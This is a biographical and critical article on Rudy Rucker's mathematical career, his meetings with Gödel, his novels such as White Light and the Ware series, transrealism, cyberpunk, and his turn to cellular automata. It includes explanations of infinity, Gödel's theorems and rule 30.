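# Rudy Rucker: mathematician, cyberpunk novelist and computer scientist

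## Mathematical training and first books, 1946 to 1980

Rudy Rucker (born 1946) is an American mathematician, science fiction novelist and former professor of computer science. He trained in set theory, the branch of mathematics that studies collections of objects, including infinite collections of different sizes. In the 1980s he helped found cyberpunk, a science fiction movement about computers, drugs and street life in the near future.

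Rucker grew up in Louisville, Kentucky, and placed his first story in an amateur magazine in 1962, according to his entry in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*. His memoir, *Nested Scrolls*, is the fullest account of these years. In it, he says that at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania he gave up physics for mathematics, skipped most of his classes and graduated in 1967 with a straight C average. Rutgers University in New Jersey had offered his fiancée, Sylvia, a scholarship in French, and the chairman of French talked the chairman of mathematics into taking Rucker as a graduate student.

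At Rutgers he began going to lectures and doing the homework, which he had not done before. He finished his master's in 1969 and asked the logician Erik Ellentuck to supervise his doctorate. Set theory appealed to him because it felt like "mathematical theology" and its most famous problem was still open.

### Comparing infinities

Set theorists say that two infinite collections have the same size if they can pair each member of one with exactly one member of the other and leave nothing over. By this definition, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because 1 pairs with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on, even though the even numbers seem to be only half of the whole numbers.

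Georg Cantor, the German mathematician who founded the subject, showed in 1874 that the whole numbers and the points on a line fail it. His best-known proof came later, in 1891, and is called the diagonal argument. Suppose someone claims to have matched the whole numbers with all the decimals between 0 and 1, and the list begins like this:

| Whole number | Its decimal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.**5**173… |
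| 2 | 0.2**2**90… |
| 3 | 0.84**4**1… |
| 4 | 0.306**7**… |

We can write a new decimal by going down the diagonal of bold digits, putting a 4 wherever the bold digit is 5 and a 5 everywhere else. The result here starts 0.4555…. It differs from the first number in the first place, from the second in the second place, and so on, so it appears nowhere on the list. Adding it to the list doesn't help, because the same method then produces another missing number. We use only 4s and 5s because some numbers can be written in two ways, such as 0.4999… and 0.5000…. The line has more points than there are whole numbers, because every attempt to match them leaves out a point.

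Cantor named the size of the whole numbers alef-null, the next infinite size alef-one, and the one after that alef-two. The continuum problem is whether any infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the points on a line. Cantor guessed that none does, which would make the number of points on a line alef-one. In 1940 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that this guess cannot be disproved from the standard axioms of set theory, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed that it cannot be proved from them either. Both results assume that the axioms are free of contradiction.

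Mathematicians disagree about what that stalemate means. Formalists regard mathematics as a game of symbols played by fixed rules, so they think a question has no answer if the rules cannot settle it. Gödel, a Platonist, thought sets exist whether or not anyone studies them, so he believed the line has a definite size and the axioms are too weak to determine it.

### Gödel's theorem, the thesis and the visits

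Gödel was already famous for his incompleteness theorem, published in 1931. It applies to any system of axioms and rules that can be written down in full, never produces a contradiction, and is strong enough for basic arithmetic. Gödel showed that some true statement about whole numbers can't be proved within such a system. Rucker (1982), in *Infinity and the Mind*, sketches the proof with a machine that works through the rules and prints every theorem. The sentence "This machine will never print this sentence" would be false if the machine printed it. So a machine that prints only truths never prints it, and the sentence is true. The hard part was turning that sentence into arithmetic, which Gödel did by giving every statement a code number. The result was a claim that a certain equation has no whole-number solutions. It followed, as a second theorem, that no such system can prove itself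 free of contradiction.

Rucker's thesis started from a close relative of this result. No mathematical formula can define Truth, the set of code numbers of all true mathematical statements. Anyone who had such a formula could use it to build a sentence amounting to "This sentence isn't true", which is true exactly when it isn't. Rucker asked whether every other undefinable set can be used to define Truth. If so, the undefinability of truth is the only reason anything is undefinable, or as he liked to put it, undefinability is truth. He worked on this in 1971, mostly lying on the parquet floor of the mathematics department's abandoned old building, and proved that the answer is yes for the constructible sets, the restricted universe that Gödel had used in his 1940 proof.

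Rucker had wanted to write a different thesis. Ellentuck had helped him with an earlier result, but took offence when Rucker presented it at a conference without mentioning the help, and insisted that they publish it jointly. Rucker then had to find a topic alone. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Rudolf V. Rucker* lists the dissertation as "Definable Sets", with Ellentuck as adviser and 1973 as the date; the 1974 journal version is titled "Undefinable Sets". Rucker left Rutgers for a job in August 1972 and returned to defend the thesis the following January, so both 1972 and 1973 are given as the end of his graduate studies. He judged the work publishable but too slight to win him a research post.

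In 1970 a photocopy of a handwritten manuscript by Kurt Gödel appeared in Rucker's department mailbox. In it, Gödel argued that the number of points on a line is probably alef-two. The argument used sequences of steeper and steeper curves, ranking one curve above another if it eventually rises above the other and stays there. Rucker gave a seminar on the manuscript, found gaps in it, and wrote to Gödel with questions. Gödel rarely answered letters, but Rucker was attending a weekly seminar at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where Gödel worked. One day Gödel telephoned the seminar room and invited him over.

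Rucker met Kurt Gödel three times. *Memories of Kurt Gödel* (Rucker, 1982) puts all three visits in 1972, while his memoir spreads them over a couple of years. The essay's date is more reliable because he wrote it closer to the events and drew on his notes. Rucker pressed Gödel on how anyone could "see" an infinite set. Gödel replied that the same possibilities of thought are open to everyone and that nobody can change them at will, so they are real. Rucker compares this to the Empire State Building, which is real because almost anyone can go and look at it. A formalist could easily answer that people also agree on the legal moves in chess, yet nobody thinks chess existed before people invented it.

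In another exchange, about free will, Rucker objected that if a theory predicted all his actions, he could read it and do the opposite. Gödel accepted the reasoning but concluded that the theory exists and no mischievous person will ever learn it. In the same way, he said, time travel is possible, but no traveller will ever manage to kill his past self. Rucker later used this kind of reasoning himself.

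### Geneseo, 1972 to 1978

Rucker's job was at a state college in Geneseo, in upstate New York, where he took over the course on the foundations of geometry. He disliked the textbooks, many of which had no pictures, so he wrote his own notes, about ten mimeographed pages a week. He built them around A Square, the hero of Edwin Abbott's 1884 novel *Flatland*.

A Square lives in a plane. If a sphere passes through it, he sees a dot that grows into a circle, shrinks and disappears. He cannot point in the direction the sphere came from, but he can reason about it. People can reason the same way about a fourth direction at right angles to the three they know. A four-dimensional sphere crossing a room would look like a ball that appears, grows, shrinks and disappears.

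Physicists also call time the fourth dimension, and Rucker wanted to work out how this fits with the idea of a fourth dimension of space. If the successive moments of Flatland are stacked like sheets of paper, A Square's whole life becomes a solid column, with time as its height. Later versions of the notes also covered special relativity and whether the passage of time is an illusion, a question on which Gödel had firm views.

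Rucker taught the course about five times. Textbook publishers found his notes too odd, but Dover, a reprint house whose mathematics books he had read since boyhood, bought them outright for a thousand dollars in 1976 and published them early in 1977 as *Geometry, Relativity and the Fourth Dimension*. Rucker later guessed that Dover had sold 300,000 copies and called it his most successful book, but in his memoir he gives that place to *Infinity and the Mind*, which he says has over half a million copies in print.

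His first novel, *Spacetime Donuts*, dates from 1976. He began it the day after a Rolling Stones concert and made it up as he went along, drawing on his graduate school years for the hero. The novel is based on one speculation, which he called circular scale, that anything that keeps shrinking eventually returns to where it started, at its original size. The book also has characters who plug their minds into their society's central computer. The novelist and editor Frederik Pohl sent it back, writing in a friendly note that it was fun but wasn't science fiction. A small magazine, *Unearth*, began serialising it in 1978 but folded after two of the three instalments.

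The same year, Geneseo refused him tenure. In his memoir, Rucker attributes this to a department split into two hostile camps, senior colleagues who disliked him, his long hair, and an administration looking for posts to cut in a recession. One colleague complained that an exercise in his geometry book used a calculus symbol, though the course didn't require calculus. Rucker had popular classes, a book and several papers, so his grievance is understandable. But he also admits that he wasn't managing to prove any really big theorems and that his academic career was going nowhere.

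### Heidelberg and *White Light*

The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, which brings foreign scholars to Germany, invited him to the University of Heidelberg for a year because of his papers on infinity, then renewed the grant for a second year. *Rudy Rucker* (2013), a profile in the science fiction trade magazine Locus, also places him at Geneseo until 1978 and then in Heidelberg for two years.

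Rucker had a quiet office and no teaching. For some months he worked on the continuum problem and read Cantor's philosophical essays in German, which treat infinity in mathematics, in physics and in God as parts of one subject. By the start of 1979 he had accepted that he would never solve the problem, and he instead wrote a novel about it, *White Light*, which he finished that summer. A literary agency charged him a reading fee and turned the book down. He then sold it himself to Virgin Books in Britain and Ace Books in the United States, which both published it in 1980.

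Felix Rayman, the narrator of *White Light* (Rucker, 1980), is an unhappy mathematics teacher at a college very like Geneseo. Rucker later coined the word transrealism for fiction that tells the author's own life through science fiction devices. Felix leaves his body during a nap and ends up in Cimön, an afterlife where infinite things are commonplace. He comes to a hotel with alef-null rooms, all occupied. When the clerk asks how he could fit in another guest, Felix tells him to move the guest in Room 1 to Room 2, the guest in Room 2 to Room 3, and so on, which leaves Room 1 free. This applies Cantor's pairing test, matching the numbers from 1 upwards to the numbers from 2 upwards. The mathematician David Hilbert used the same example in his popular lectures, and Felix meets him at the hotel at tea.

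Mount On rises behind the hotel, and the plot on its slopes comes from set theory. Felix climbs with Franx, a talkative giant beetle. They pass infinitely many cliffs the same way Felix crossed the fields to the hotel, when he took a minute to reach the first boulder, half a minute for the next, a quarter for the one after, and so two minutes for all of them. More cliffs lie above the first infinity, so the climbers fold speed-ups inside speed-ups until they come to rest at a ledge that mathematicians call epsilon-zero. Felix realises that they are no nearer to alef-one. Every point they can reach this way has only alef-null cliffs below it because, by a theorem of set theory, alef-null stretches of alef-null cliffs still add up to alef-null cliffs. Alef-one lies beyond all such points, so climbing faster won't get them there.

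Franx, a beetle, describes epsilon-zero as alef-null raised to the power alef-null, alef-null times in a row. This works only for ordinals, numbers that mark positions in an infinite queue. As a statement about sizes, it is wrong, since alef-null to the power alef-null is already as big as the continuum.

While they rest, Felix picks a blade of grass that splits into ten at every fork and watches a bug crawl up it. The bug takes branch 3, then 6, then 1. If it went on forever, its route would give a decimal beginning 0.361, so the blade has as many routes as a line has points. The continuum problem is whether this infinity is the same size as alef-one, the next great landmark on the mountain.

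Ink 19's 1998 review of a reissue of *White Light* praises the book's clear and logical examples of how one infinity can exceed another, but the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction remarks that the thought experiments in Rucker's fiction sometimes make heavy demands on readers. Both descriptions fit this novel, because anyone can follow the hotel, but epsilon-zero gets only a few lines of dialogue and a newcomer will probably miss the point. In a 1995 preface to *Infinity and the Mind*, Rucker called the novel "a kind of para-solution to the Continuum Problem".

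### Minds and machines in *Infinity and the Mind*

He drafted *Infinity and the Mind* alongside the novel, using his Heidelberg lectures and the notes for a philosophy of mathematics course he had taught at Geneseo, and finished it in Virginia early in 1981. Most of it introduces infinity to general readers. One chapter discusses whether a machine could think as people do, a question on which Rucker had changed his mind. He recalls in *Can Robots See God?* that in the 1970s he thought it possible to argue convincingly that no program can fully emulate a human mind.

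The usual argument that minds are not machines relies on Gödel's second theorem. Suppose someone writes down a complete description, K, of how human beings reason about mathematics. If mathematical intuition perceives real objects, as Gödel believed, it never contradicts itself, so anyone who reads K can see that K is consistent. But by the theorem, nobody can prove K's consistency using K's own rules. People therefore know something that K leaves out, so K is not complete. The philosopher John Lucas made this argument, and the physicist Roger Penrose later did too.

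Rucker follows Gödel to a weaker conclusion, that people cannot write out and understand a program with exactly their own mathematical powers. A machine running such a program might still exist, provided nobody can understand the program well enough to prove it consistent.

Rucker suggests that people could build a machine too complicated to understand by letting it evolve. He imagines a few thousand robots on the Moon with orders to mine, smelt and build more robots. Each copies its program into its offspring with random changes, perhaps set by counting cosmic rays, and pairs of robots can shuffle their programs together. The robots compete for materials, and the better programs spread. In practice, he adds, the process would begin in a laboratory, with thousands of programs competing on test scores to be copied. He thought a few years of running time might be enough to show significant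 results.

He later revised his rebuttal of Lucas. The 1982 book contained a technical note arguing that the code number of any humanlike program must be too long for a person ever to name, so nobody could even state that the program was consistent. In the 1995 preface he called his treatment of the question definitive, but in the 2005 preface he withdrew the note after discovering a mistake in conversation with two philosophers in Leuven. A short recipe could define such a program, even if nobody could comprehend the program itself. The recipe would be to start with a million random programs, fix the source of randomness, and breed them for a billion generations against a set list of tests on books, films and games.

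He then turned to a reply that the philosopher Hilary Putnam had published in 1960. Watching a machine behave sensibly, for however long, doesn't prove that it will never contradict itself, so the human observer lacks the extra knowledge that Lucas's argument requires. This defence is stronger than the one Rucker lost because it doesn't depend on the program's length. Rucker points out that it also applies to people, since you can share an office with someone for fifteen years, confident of their sanity, and then be proved wrong.

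The chapter's account of consciousness is much less secure. Rucker divides a person into hardware (the body and brain), software (memories, skills and habits) and the bare feeling "I am", which stays the same when the other two change. He argues that because everyone expresses this feeling in the same words, there may be only one consciousness, shared by all. And since "I am" expresses nothing beyond existence, he concludes that whatever exists has the feeling, including rocks and robots. He had tried out part of this argument on Gödel by telephone in March 1977, and Gödel agreed that there is a single Mind and that it is everywhere. But using the same words doesn't show that people share a mind, just as everyone's use of the word "here" doesn't show that they are all in one place. By 2005 Rucker conceded that he had argued "somewhat disingenuously", and that a person's core consciousness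 more plausibly depends on particular activities in the brain, which a program could also model.

Rucker had meanwhile used the evolving Moon robots in *Software*, a second novel he wrote in Heidelberg, in which they copy a man's mind into a robot body. He finished it in the summer of 1980 and sold it to Ace. He knew the theory of computation from logic but almost nothing about actual computers. Near the end of his stay, he took a programming course and punched a deck of cards that simulated a universal Turing machine, the logicians' model of a computer that can carry out any computation. He did this partly so that he could tell interviewers he knew some computer science.

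## The Ware novels, cyberpunk and transrealism, 1980 to 1986

Rucker's only job offer in the United States came from Randolph-Macon Woman's College in Lynchburg, Virginia, which had a mathematics department of three. According to *Nested Scrolls* (Rucker, 2011), the chairman wanted to fire him after about three months because he wasn't collecting homework, but backed off when he began collecting it. In the autumn of 1981 the dean wrote that the college was letting him go, but gave no reason. In *Rudy Rucker's Biography*, a page on his website, Rucker leaves out the firing and says that after two years he "decided to give full-time writing a try". He made that decision only after he had lost the job and couldn't face looking for another.

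The family stayed in Lynchburg, where the mortgage was low and Sylvia worked as a schoolteacher. Rucker rented a room for fifty dollars a month in a run-down house owned by a graphic design firm, and he wrote there on weekdays from 1982 to 1986. Before leaving, he carved the titles and dates of six books into the soft plastic top of his desk.

| Book | Kind | Written | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
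| *The Fourth Dimension* | popular mathematics | September 1982 to February 1983 | 1984 |
| *Master of Space and Time* | novel | February to June 1983 | 1984 |
| *All the Visions* | memoir | two weeks in June 1983 | 1991 |
| *The Secret of Life* | novel | June 1983 to June 1984 | 1985 |
| *Mind Tools* | popular mathematics | June 1984 to December 1985 | 1987 |
| *Wetware* | novel | December 1985 to May 1986 | 1988 |

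*Master of Space and Time* is a three-wishes story in which three people in turn can remake the world as they like. Rucker wrote it in an older, friendlier style of science fiction, hoping it would sell better, but worried that he was selling out. He typed *All the Visions* on a single roll of paper, as Jack Kerouac had typed *On the Road*. At first no publisher wanted it, but a small press finally took it.

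### *Software* and its sequels

His best-known novel, *Software*, which he wrote in Heidelberg, was already in print. Ace had published it in January 1982. Rucker (2019) says in *All the Interviews* that it has two main ideas. One is that robots could copy themselves and evolve, which he also described in *Infinity and the Mind*, and the other is that a robot could run the "software" of a human personality.

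Cobb Anderson, a computer scientist, builds the first dozen of these robots, the boppers. Their circuits work only at very low temperatures, so they live on the Moon. Their programs contain a version of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which make robots protect and obey people. Cobb gives the boppers free will indirectly, by letting it evolve. They must keep building new versions of themselves, so that natural selection can work on them, and one of them, Ralph Numbers, eventually overcomes the built-in laws and starts making his own choices. Numbers leads a revolt in 2001, and the authorities on Earth try Cobb for treason.

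By 2020 Cobb is old and poor, drinking sherry on a beach in Florida. His second-hand artificial heart is failing and he can't afford another. A robot that looks exactly like him invites him to the Moon, where the boppers will make him immortal. He travels with Sta-Hi Mooney, a young cab driver who has just escaped a gang that wanted to eat his brain while he was still alive.

On the Moon, Cobb learns what the offer involves when the boppers take his brain apart, record its patterns and run them as a program that controls a robot body. The gang in Florida was using the same method to collect minds. Cobb has also arrived during a civil war between the big boppers, which want to merge every robot's mind into their own processors, and the little boppers, which are fighting to stay separate.

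In 1979 Rucker couldn't imagine a computer that was as powerful as a brain and small enough to fit in a skull, so Cobb's new brain follows his body around in a refrigerated van disguised as an ice-cream truck. It's a good joke about immortality, since Cobb has escaped a failing heart but now depends on a refrigerator. Rucker admits the idea has dated, but he likes the truck as a symbol of an organisation that completely controls its agents.

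It is harder to say whether the robot is still Cobb. Rucker's account of the self in *Infinity and the Mind* implies that the copy lacks nothing that matters, since it has Cobb's software and, on that account, everything has the feeling "I am". But the boppers could run the same software in two bodies at once. Both would remember being Cobb, yet they could not both be the man who died on the operating table.

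Rucker modelled Cobb on his father, who had left his marriage, was drinking heavily and had recently had a heart bypass. The operation changed him so much that he almost seemed to have a new body. Rucker based Sta-Hi on his friend Dennis Poague, who always said exactly what he was thinking.

*Wetware* reverses the plot of *Software*. The boppers try to prove themselves equal to people by building people, and find a way to write a robot's personality into human genes. Humans then wipe out the boppers with a mould that ruins silicon chips. The mould also infects the intelligent plastic that boppers use for skin and makes it cleverer. *Wetware* was Rucker's thirteenth book and the first he wrote on a computer. He drafted most of it in six weeks and took the rhythms of the boppers' speech from Kerouac.

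He didn't return to the series for nearly ten years. In *Freeware* (1997) the mouldy plastic has become a population of "moldies", who are American citizens by 2053. Aliens who travel through space as coded signals take over any moldie that decodes them. In *Realware* (2000) the aliens give people a device that makes any object its owner can specify. Rucker saw this as the final reduction of reality to information. Weidenbaum (2026), in *OMAC YOUR ENTHUSIASM (14)*, considers "a deliberate messiness" essential to the series.

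### Who thought of software immortality first?

Rucker has long felt that he deserves more credit for the idea behind Cobb's second life. On his website he complains about *The Sixth Day*, an Arnold Schwarzenegger film about copied minds. The film, whose villain is called Drucker, came out soon after its producers dropped their option on *Software*. Rucker insists that the novel's ideas were not "in the air" in 1980 and that he had to work hard to find them. In *rudy predicted software immortality*, Rucker (2024) concedes that some earlier science fiction dealt with the subject, but claims to have been the first to write about it "in a semi-realistic way".

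The earlier fiction offers stronger precedents than this concession suggests. Frederik Pohl, who later turned down *Spacetime Donuts* as an editor, published "The Tunnel under the World" in 1955. In that story, an advertising company copies the minds of people killed in an explosion into tiny robots and tests slogans on them. In Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars* (1956), a city's computer stores its citizens' minds between lives and then gives them new bodies. In John Varley's *The Ophiuchi Hotline* (1977), people record their memories so that a clone can take over if they die.

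The philosopher Daniel Dennett came closest to *Software* in "Where Am I?" (1978), a story he wrote to explore personal identity. Scientists move his brain to a vat, where it controls his body by radio, and then build a computer copy of the brain that can control it just as well. The story anticipates both Cobb's program and his truck.

So others had imagined, in print and before Rucker, a copied mind, a stored mind that survives death, and a computer that does the work of a particular person's brain. His claim holds only in a narrower form, that *Software* is an early novel that follows one man from the dissection of his brain to everyday life as a program and treats his mind throughout as software. The word "software" was still little known when Rucker picked it up from an article in *Scientific American*. He may well have worked out the idea for himself, helped by his talks with Gödel.

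### The Philip K. Dick Awards

*Software* won the first Philip K. Dick Award in 1983. Admirers of Dick, a novelist, founded the award after he died in 1982. It goes to a science fiction or fantasy book first published in the United States as a paperback, because much of Dick's own work appeared that way. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Philip K. Dick Award 1983* lists three judges, the novelists Thomas Disch, Ursula K. Le Guin and Norman Spinrad.

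*Wetware* shared the 1989 Philip K. Dick Award with Paul McAuley's *Four Hundred Billion Stars*, according to the Science Fiction Awards Database. Charles Platt, one of that year's five judges, was a friend of Rucker's, but so was Marc Laidlaw, one of the losing finalists.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on Rucker also credits *Freeware* with the award, which is a mistake. *Freeware* came out in 1997, and the encyclopedia's own list of winners, *Philip K Dick Award*, gives Stepan Chapman's *The Troika* as the winner for that year's books. The awards database run with Locus lists two nominations for Rucker, both of them wins, so *Freeware* was not a finalist.

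### Transrealism

Between the two awards, Rucker set out a theory of his own writing in *A Transrealist Manifesto*, which the bulletin of the Science Fiction Writers of America published in 1983. He argues that realistic fiction is "all burnt out" and that science fiction can revive it. The genre's familiar devices stand for ordinary experiences: time travel is memory, flight is enlightenment, and telepathy is the ability to communicate fully. Writers can use these devices to bring a story's hidden feelings into the open and make them part of the plot.

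Rucker argues that writers should base their characters on real people. He reasons that people carry "simulations" of their friends and relatives in their heads and can't make these behave as they wish. If a writer lets the simulations determine what the characters do, the story is less likely to turn into wish fulfilment. He also thinks writers should appear in their own stories, as neurotic and ineffectual as anyone else.

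Rucker advises against an outline because he thinks readers will guess the ending of any book whose author knows it in advance. He compares plotting to drawing a maze. The writer starts with some characters, a setting and a few key scenes, and leaves gaps, in the form of unexplained events, that later strands of the plot can connect to. If there is no gap in the right place, the writer goes back and adds one.

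*The Secret of Life*, which he began that summer, retells his life from 1963 to 1967, when he was finishing school and studying at Swarthmore. Its hero, Conrad Bunger, shares Rucker's wild times at college and his courtship of Sylvia. Conrad also discovers that he is an alien, a creature of flame that came from a flying saucer and lodged in a human spine, which makes literal the feeling many students have of not belonging among the people around them. *The Sex Sphere* (1983) treats Rucker's Heidelberg years in the same way. A married couple with three children meet a giant pair of buttocks from the fourth dimension, and the husband and wife take turns narrating.

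The method didn't always protect him from wish fulfilment. After Randolph-Macon fired him, he started *Twinks*, a novel set after a third world war and the only one he never finished. He was so resentful that he made the villains too bad and the heroes too good. Evidently, a character based on a real enemy can be as much of a puppet as an invented one. Rucker deliberately left himself out of *Software* to give the other characters more room, which suggests that the author's presence is optional too.

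The manifesto calls transrealism "the only valid approach to literature at this point in history", which is hard to take seriously. In his preface to *Transreal Trilogy*, Rucker later described it as a young man's proclamation. He told the science fiction magazine *Lightspeed* that he now rarely turns a whole period of his life into a coded novel.

He didn't claim to have invented the practice. The word came from a blurb that called Dick's *A Scanner Darkly* "a transcendental autobiography", and he counted Dick and Robert Sheckley, his favourite writer as a boy, as earlier transrealists. The term was revived three decades later, when the critic Damien Walter declared transrealism the first major literary movement of the twenty-first century. In *Let The Strangeness In*, Walter (2014) recalls that some science fiction fans replied that it was all just science fiction.

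### Two books of popular mathematics

Nonfiction paid better than novels. For *The Fourth Dimension*, Houghton Mifflin gave Rucker an advance worth half a year's teaching salary. In the book he returned to the subject of his Geneseo lectures. One way to picture a fourth dimension of space is to start with a point and add one dimension at a time. A point that slides sideways traces a line, a line that slides at right angles to itself traces a square, and a square that slides at right angles to itself traces a cube. Sliding the cube in a fourth direction would give a hypercube, or tesseract, with sixteen corners and eight cubes for its sides. Just as a cardboard cube unfolds into six squares, a hypercube would unfold into eight cubes.

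Someone who could move in the fourth direction could also take a coin out of a sealed box without opening it, just as a person looking down on Flatland could lift something out of a closed room. Martin Gardner, who had written the mathematical games column in *Scientific American*, showed Rucker a conjuring trick in which he made a coin pass through a rubber sheet stretched over a glass and said it had gone through the fourth dimension. Rucker offered him half his fee for the interview for the secret, but Gardner explained it for free. Gardner also lent him rare books on the subject and wrote the preface, although he disagreed with Rucker's belief in a single universal Mind.

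*Mind Tools* surveys mathematics under five headings: number, space, logic, infinity and information. Rucker's theme is that everything can be treated as information. The basic unit of information is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Twenty such answers can pick out one possibility from about a million, which is why the game of Twenty Questions works.

Counting bits in this way measures how many possibilities a message rules out. Another measure, algorithmic complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that will produce the message. A million letter A's have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random letters have high complexity because the program has to contain the whole list. Rucker also discusses logical depth, the physicist Charles Bennett's measure of how much computing it takes to get from the shortest program to the result.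 Both messages are shallow, since a computer can print either of them quickly. An oak tree is deep, in Rucker's view, because it grows from fairly compact instructions in an acorn through a very long process.

### Was Rucker a cyberpunk?

He used these measures to explain cyberpunk, a movement whose writers had embraced him before it had a name. Bruce Sterling, a younger novelist in Texas, gave *Spacetime Donuts* and *White Light* glowing reviews, then started a photocopied newsletter, *Cheap Truth*, that promoted Rucker alongside William Gibson, John Shirley, Pat Cadigan and a few others. Rucker met Gibson, Sterling and Lewis Shiner at a convention in Baltimore in September 1983, and the three then drove to Lynchburg to visit him. Gibson later wrote a couple of pages for a story that became the first chapter of *Wetware*.

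In 1985 Rucker joined a panel on cyberpunk at a convention in Austin. The moderator attacked the writers so fiercely that Shirley, Sterling and Shiner walked out. Rucker stayed because he had travelled a long way to enjoy the attention. The next year Sterling included him in *Mirrorshades*, the anthology that defined for many readers who the cyberpunk writers were.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction nevertheless maintains that Rucker can't convincingly be described as a cyberpunk. It argues that cyberpunk writers describe life in a crowded, bleak near future, where characters long for the virtual world inside the computers but don't need to understand it, whereas understanding is central for Rucker. The entry traces his fiction to Lewis Carroll's mathematical games and to *Flatland*, while cyberpunk writers drew on crime films.

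This description fits *White Light* well and explains why Rucker's books feel so different from Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984). It fits *Software* less well, because that novel has a near-future Florida, drugs and a gang of brain-eaters. It also defines cyberpunk by Gibson's kind of novel, although the movement's founders had already included Rucker. The novelist Cory Doctorow (2012), in *#cc10 Featured Content*, counts Rucker among "the original cyberpunks" and calls the Ware books the finest "high-weirdness" of the period.

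Rucker's website describes transrealism as his alternative to cyberpunk, but in an essay from the mid-1980s, reprinted in Rucker (2012), *Collected Essays*, he says he is proud to be a cyberpunk. He defines the genre there as literate science fiction that is easy to read, carries a lot of information and deals with the new ways of thinking that came from computers. Under this definition, the punk clothes are a passing detail. Punk music appealed to him because it was fast and dense, and he wanted fiction to be the same.

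He went on to argue that a boring book is objectively boring because its algorithmic complexity is low. A reader pointed out that a phone book would then be better than a novel, since its contents are close to random. Rucker accepted the objection and replaced complexity with logical depth, which the phone book lacks. Logical depth is a better measure, but it still can't rank novels. No general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given text, so nobody could calculate the scores, and the printed results of a long and pointless calculation might score very high. His definition is more useful as an account of what he was aiming for. The case for calling him a cyberpunk rests mainly on the people he associated with and the two Ware novels he wrote in those years.

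### The end of full-time writing

Neither the award nor the movement brought in much money. Ace paid advances of about five thousand dollars or less, and the books didn't sell well enough to earn more. After the 1983 award Rucker hired an agent, Susan Protter, who got him a better deal with a new firm, Bluejay Books, which published his first hardback novels. Bluejay then went bankrupt. *The Secret of Life* lost its chance of a paperback edition because the rights were tied up, and Protter took about seven years to collect the rest of his advance.

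Rucker's children needed braces and would soon need money for college, and he was tired of worrying about how to sell each book. *Mind Tools* had made him want to teach mathematics again and feel that he was missing a revolution in computing. When a friend told him about an opening at San Jose State University in California, he applied. The formal offer came on 22 March 1986, his fortieth birthday, while he was still working on *Wetware*.

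## Professor and programmer in Silicon Valley, 1986 to 2004

Rucker's interest in real computers began with colour images of cellular automata in a 1984 *Scientific American* article by Stephen Wolfram, a young British physicist. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which repeatedly updates its state by applying one simple rule to its current state and those of its neighbours. The patterns looked organic to Rucker, and he realised that he had been writing about something similar in his Ware novels, where the boppers wear a plastic skin that flickers unpredictably.

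In April 1985 he persuaded the magazine *Science 85* to send him to Princeton and Boston to meet the researchers. Wolfram was at the Institute for Advanced Study, where Rucker had visited Gödel. Wolfram had watched thousands of automata to learn what kinds there were. He thought that many natural processes that seem random follow fixed rules, but that the computation is too convoluted to compress into a formula. When Rucker asked what engineers thought of Wolfram's plan to model air turbulence with cellular automata, Wolfram replied, "Some say it's wrong, and some say it's trivial." Rucker describes the trip in Fourmilab's *Cellular Automata Laboratory*, the online manual for a program he later helped write.

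Cellular automata grew out of a question that suited the author of *Software*. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to know whether a machine could build a copy of itself. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam suggested replacing the machine parts with an imaginary grid of cells. By 1952 von Neumann had designed a pattern that could reproduce on such a grid, with 29 possible states for each cell. The pattern contained a blueprint that it both copied and followed, much as living cells do with DNA.

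*Science 85* found the article too obscure, and Rucker sold it to a science fiction magazine. By then he had decided to join the people he had interviewed.

### Rule 30 and gnarl

The simplest cellular automata have a single row of cells, each either 0 or 1. In the one that Wolfram numbered rule 30, a cell becomes 1 when exactly one of these holds:

- its left neighbour is 1;
- it or its right neighbour is 1 (or both are).

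If both hold, or neither, the cell becomes 0. Every cell changes at the same moment. Starting from a single 1, the first rows are:

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0001000 |
| 1 | 0011100 |
| 2 | 0110010 |
| 3 | 1101111 |

At step 1, for example, the middle cell and both its neighbours are 1. Both conditions hold, so the middle cell is 0 at step 2. The rightmost cell in the table is 1 at step 3 because, at step 2, its left neighbour is 1, while the cell itself and its right neighbour, just outside the table, are 0.

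If a cell became 1 whenever it or either neighbour was 1, it would be easy to work out that a pattern starting from a single 1 would contain 2,001 ones at step 1,000. Rule 30 can be stated just as briefly, but its middle column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, continues without any obvious pattern. In practice, as Rucker wrote of cellular automata in general, the best way to find out what one will do in a hundred steps is to run it for a hundred steps.

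Rucker uses the word gnarl for behaviour like this, which follows rules but is too complex to predict without running it. *Artificial Life Lab* (Rucker, 1993) traces the word from a knot in wood to Californian surfers' slang for complicated, fast-changing waves. Rucker arranges systems on a scale of disorder, from those where nothing happens or the same thing repeats, as in a crystal, to those that are random. He places gnarl just short of randomness and thinks living things belong there too. *The Quest for the Gnarl* recommends producing it on a computer by repeating a calculation many times or by running many similar calculations side by side, and a cellular automaton does both.

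Rule 30 also shows an ambiguity in Rucker's word "gnarl", which covers two different properties, being unpredictable and looking alive. On the 1993 scale, output that follows a rule but looks completely random is "pseudorandom", one step past what Rucker calls the true home of the gnarl. Much of rule 30's output is probably pseudorandom in this sense. It is very hard to predict but has little of the visible structure of a wave or a jellyfish.

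### Learning the machine

Rucker heard about the job in California from Craig Smorynski, another logician. When Rucker complained to him by phone in the autumn of 1985 about being broke, Smorynski said that San Jose State had a vacancy and that several people there admired *Infinity and the Mind*. At the interview, Rucker gave a talk on complexity, using material from *Mind Tools*. Someone in the department told him that he could earn ten per cent more by teaching computer science as well as mathematics, and he said he'd like that a lot.

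In his first term, the autumn of 1986, Rucker had to teach assembly language, the low-level code that directs a particular chip one small operation at a time. He didn't know it. William Giles, another mathematician who had moved into computing, taught the same course in the class period before his, so Rucker sat in on Giles's lectures, wrote everything down and repeated it to his own class. Rucker recalls telling students who asked for help with their homework that he couldn't do it either. His students gave him excellent ratings. By his second term he understood enough to write his first cellular automaton.

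He found programming more forgiving than logic. A gap in a proof can leave a mathematician with nothing, but a program with a small mistake may still put something interesting on the screen.

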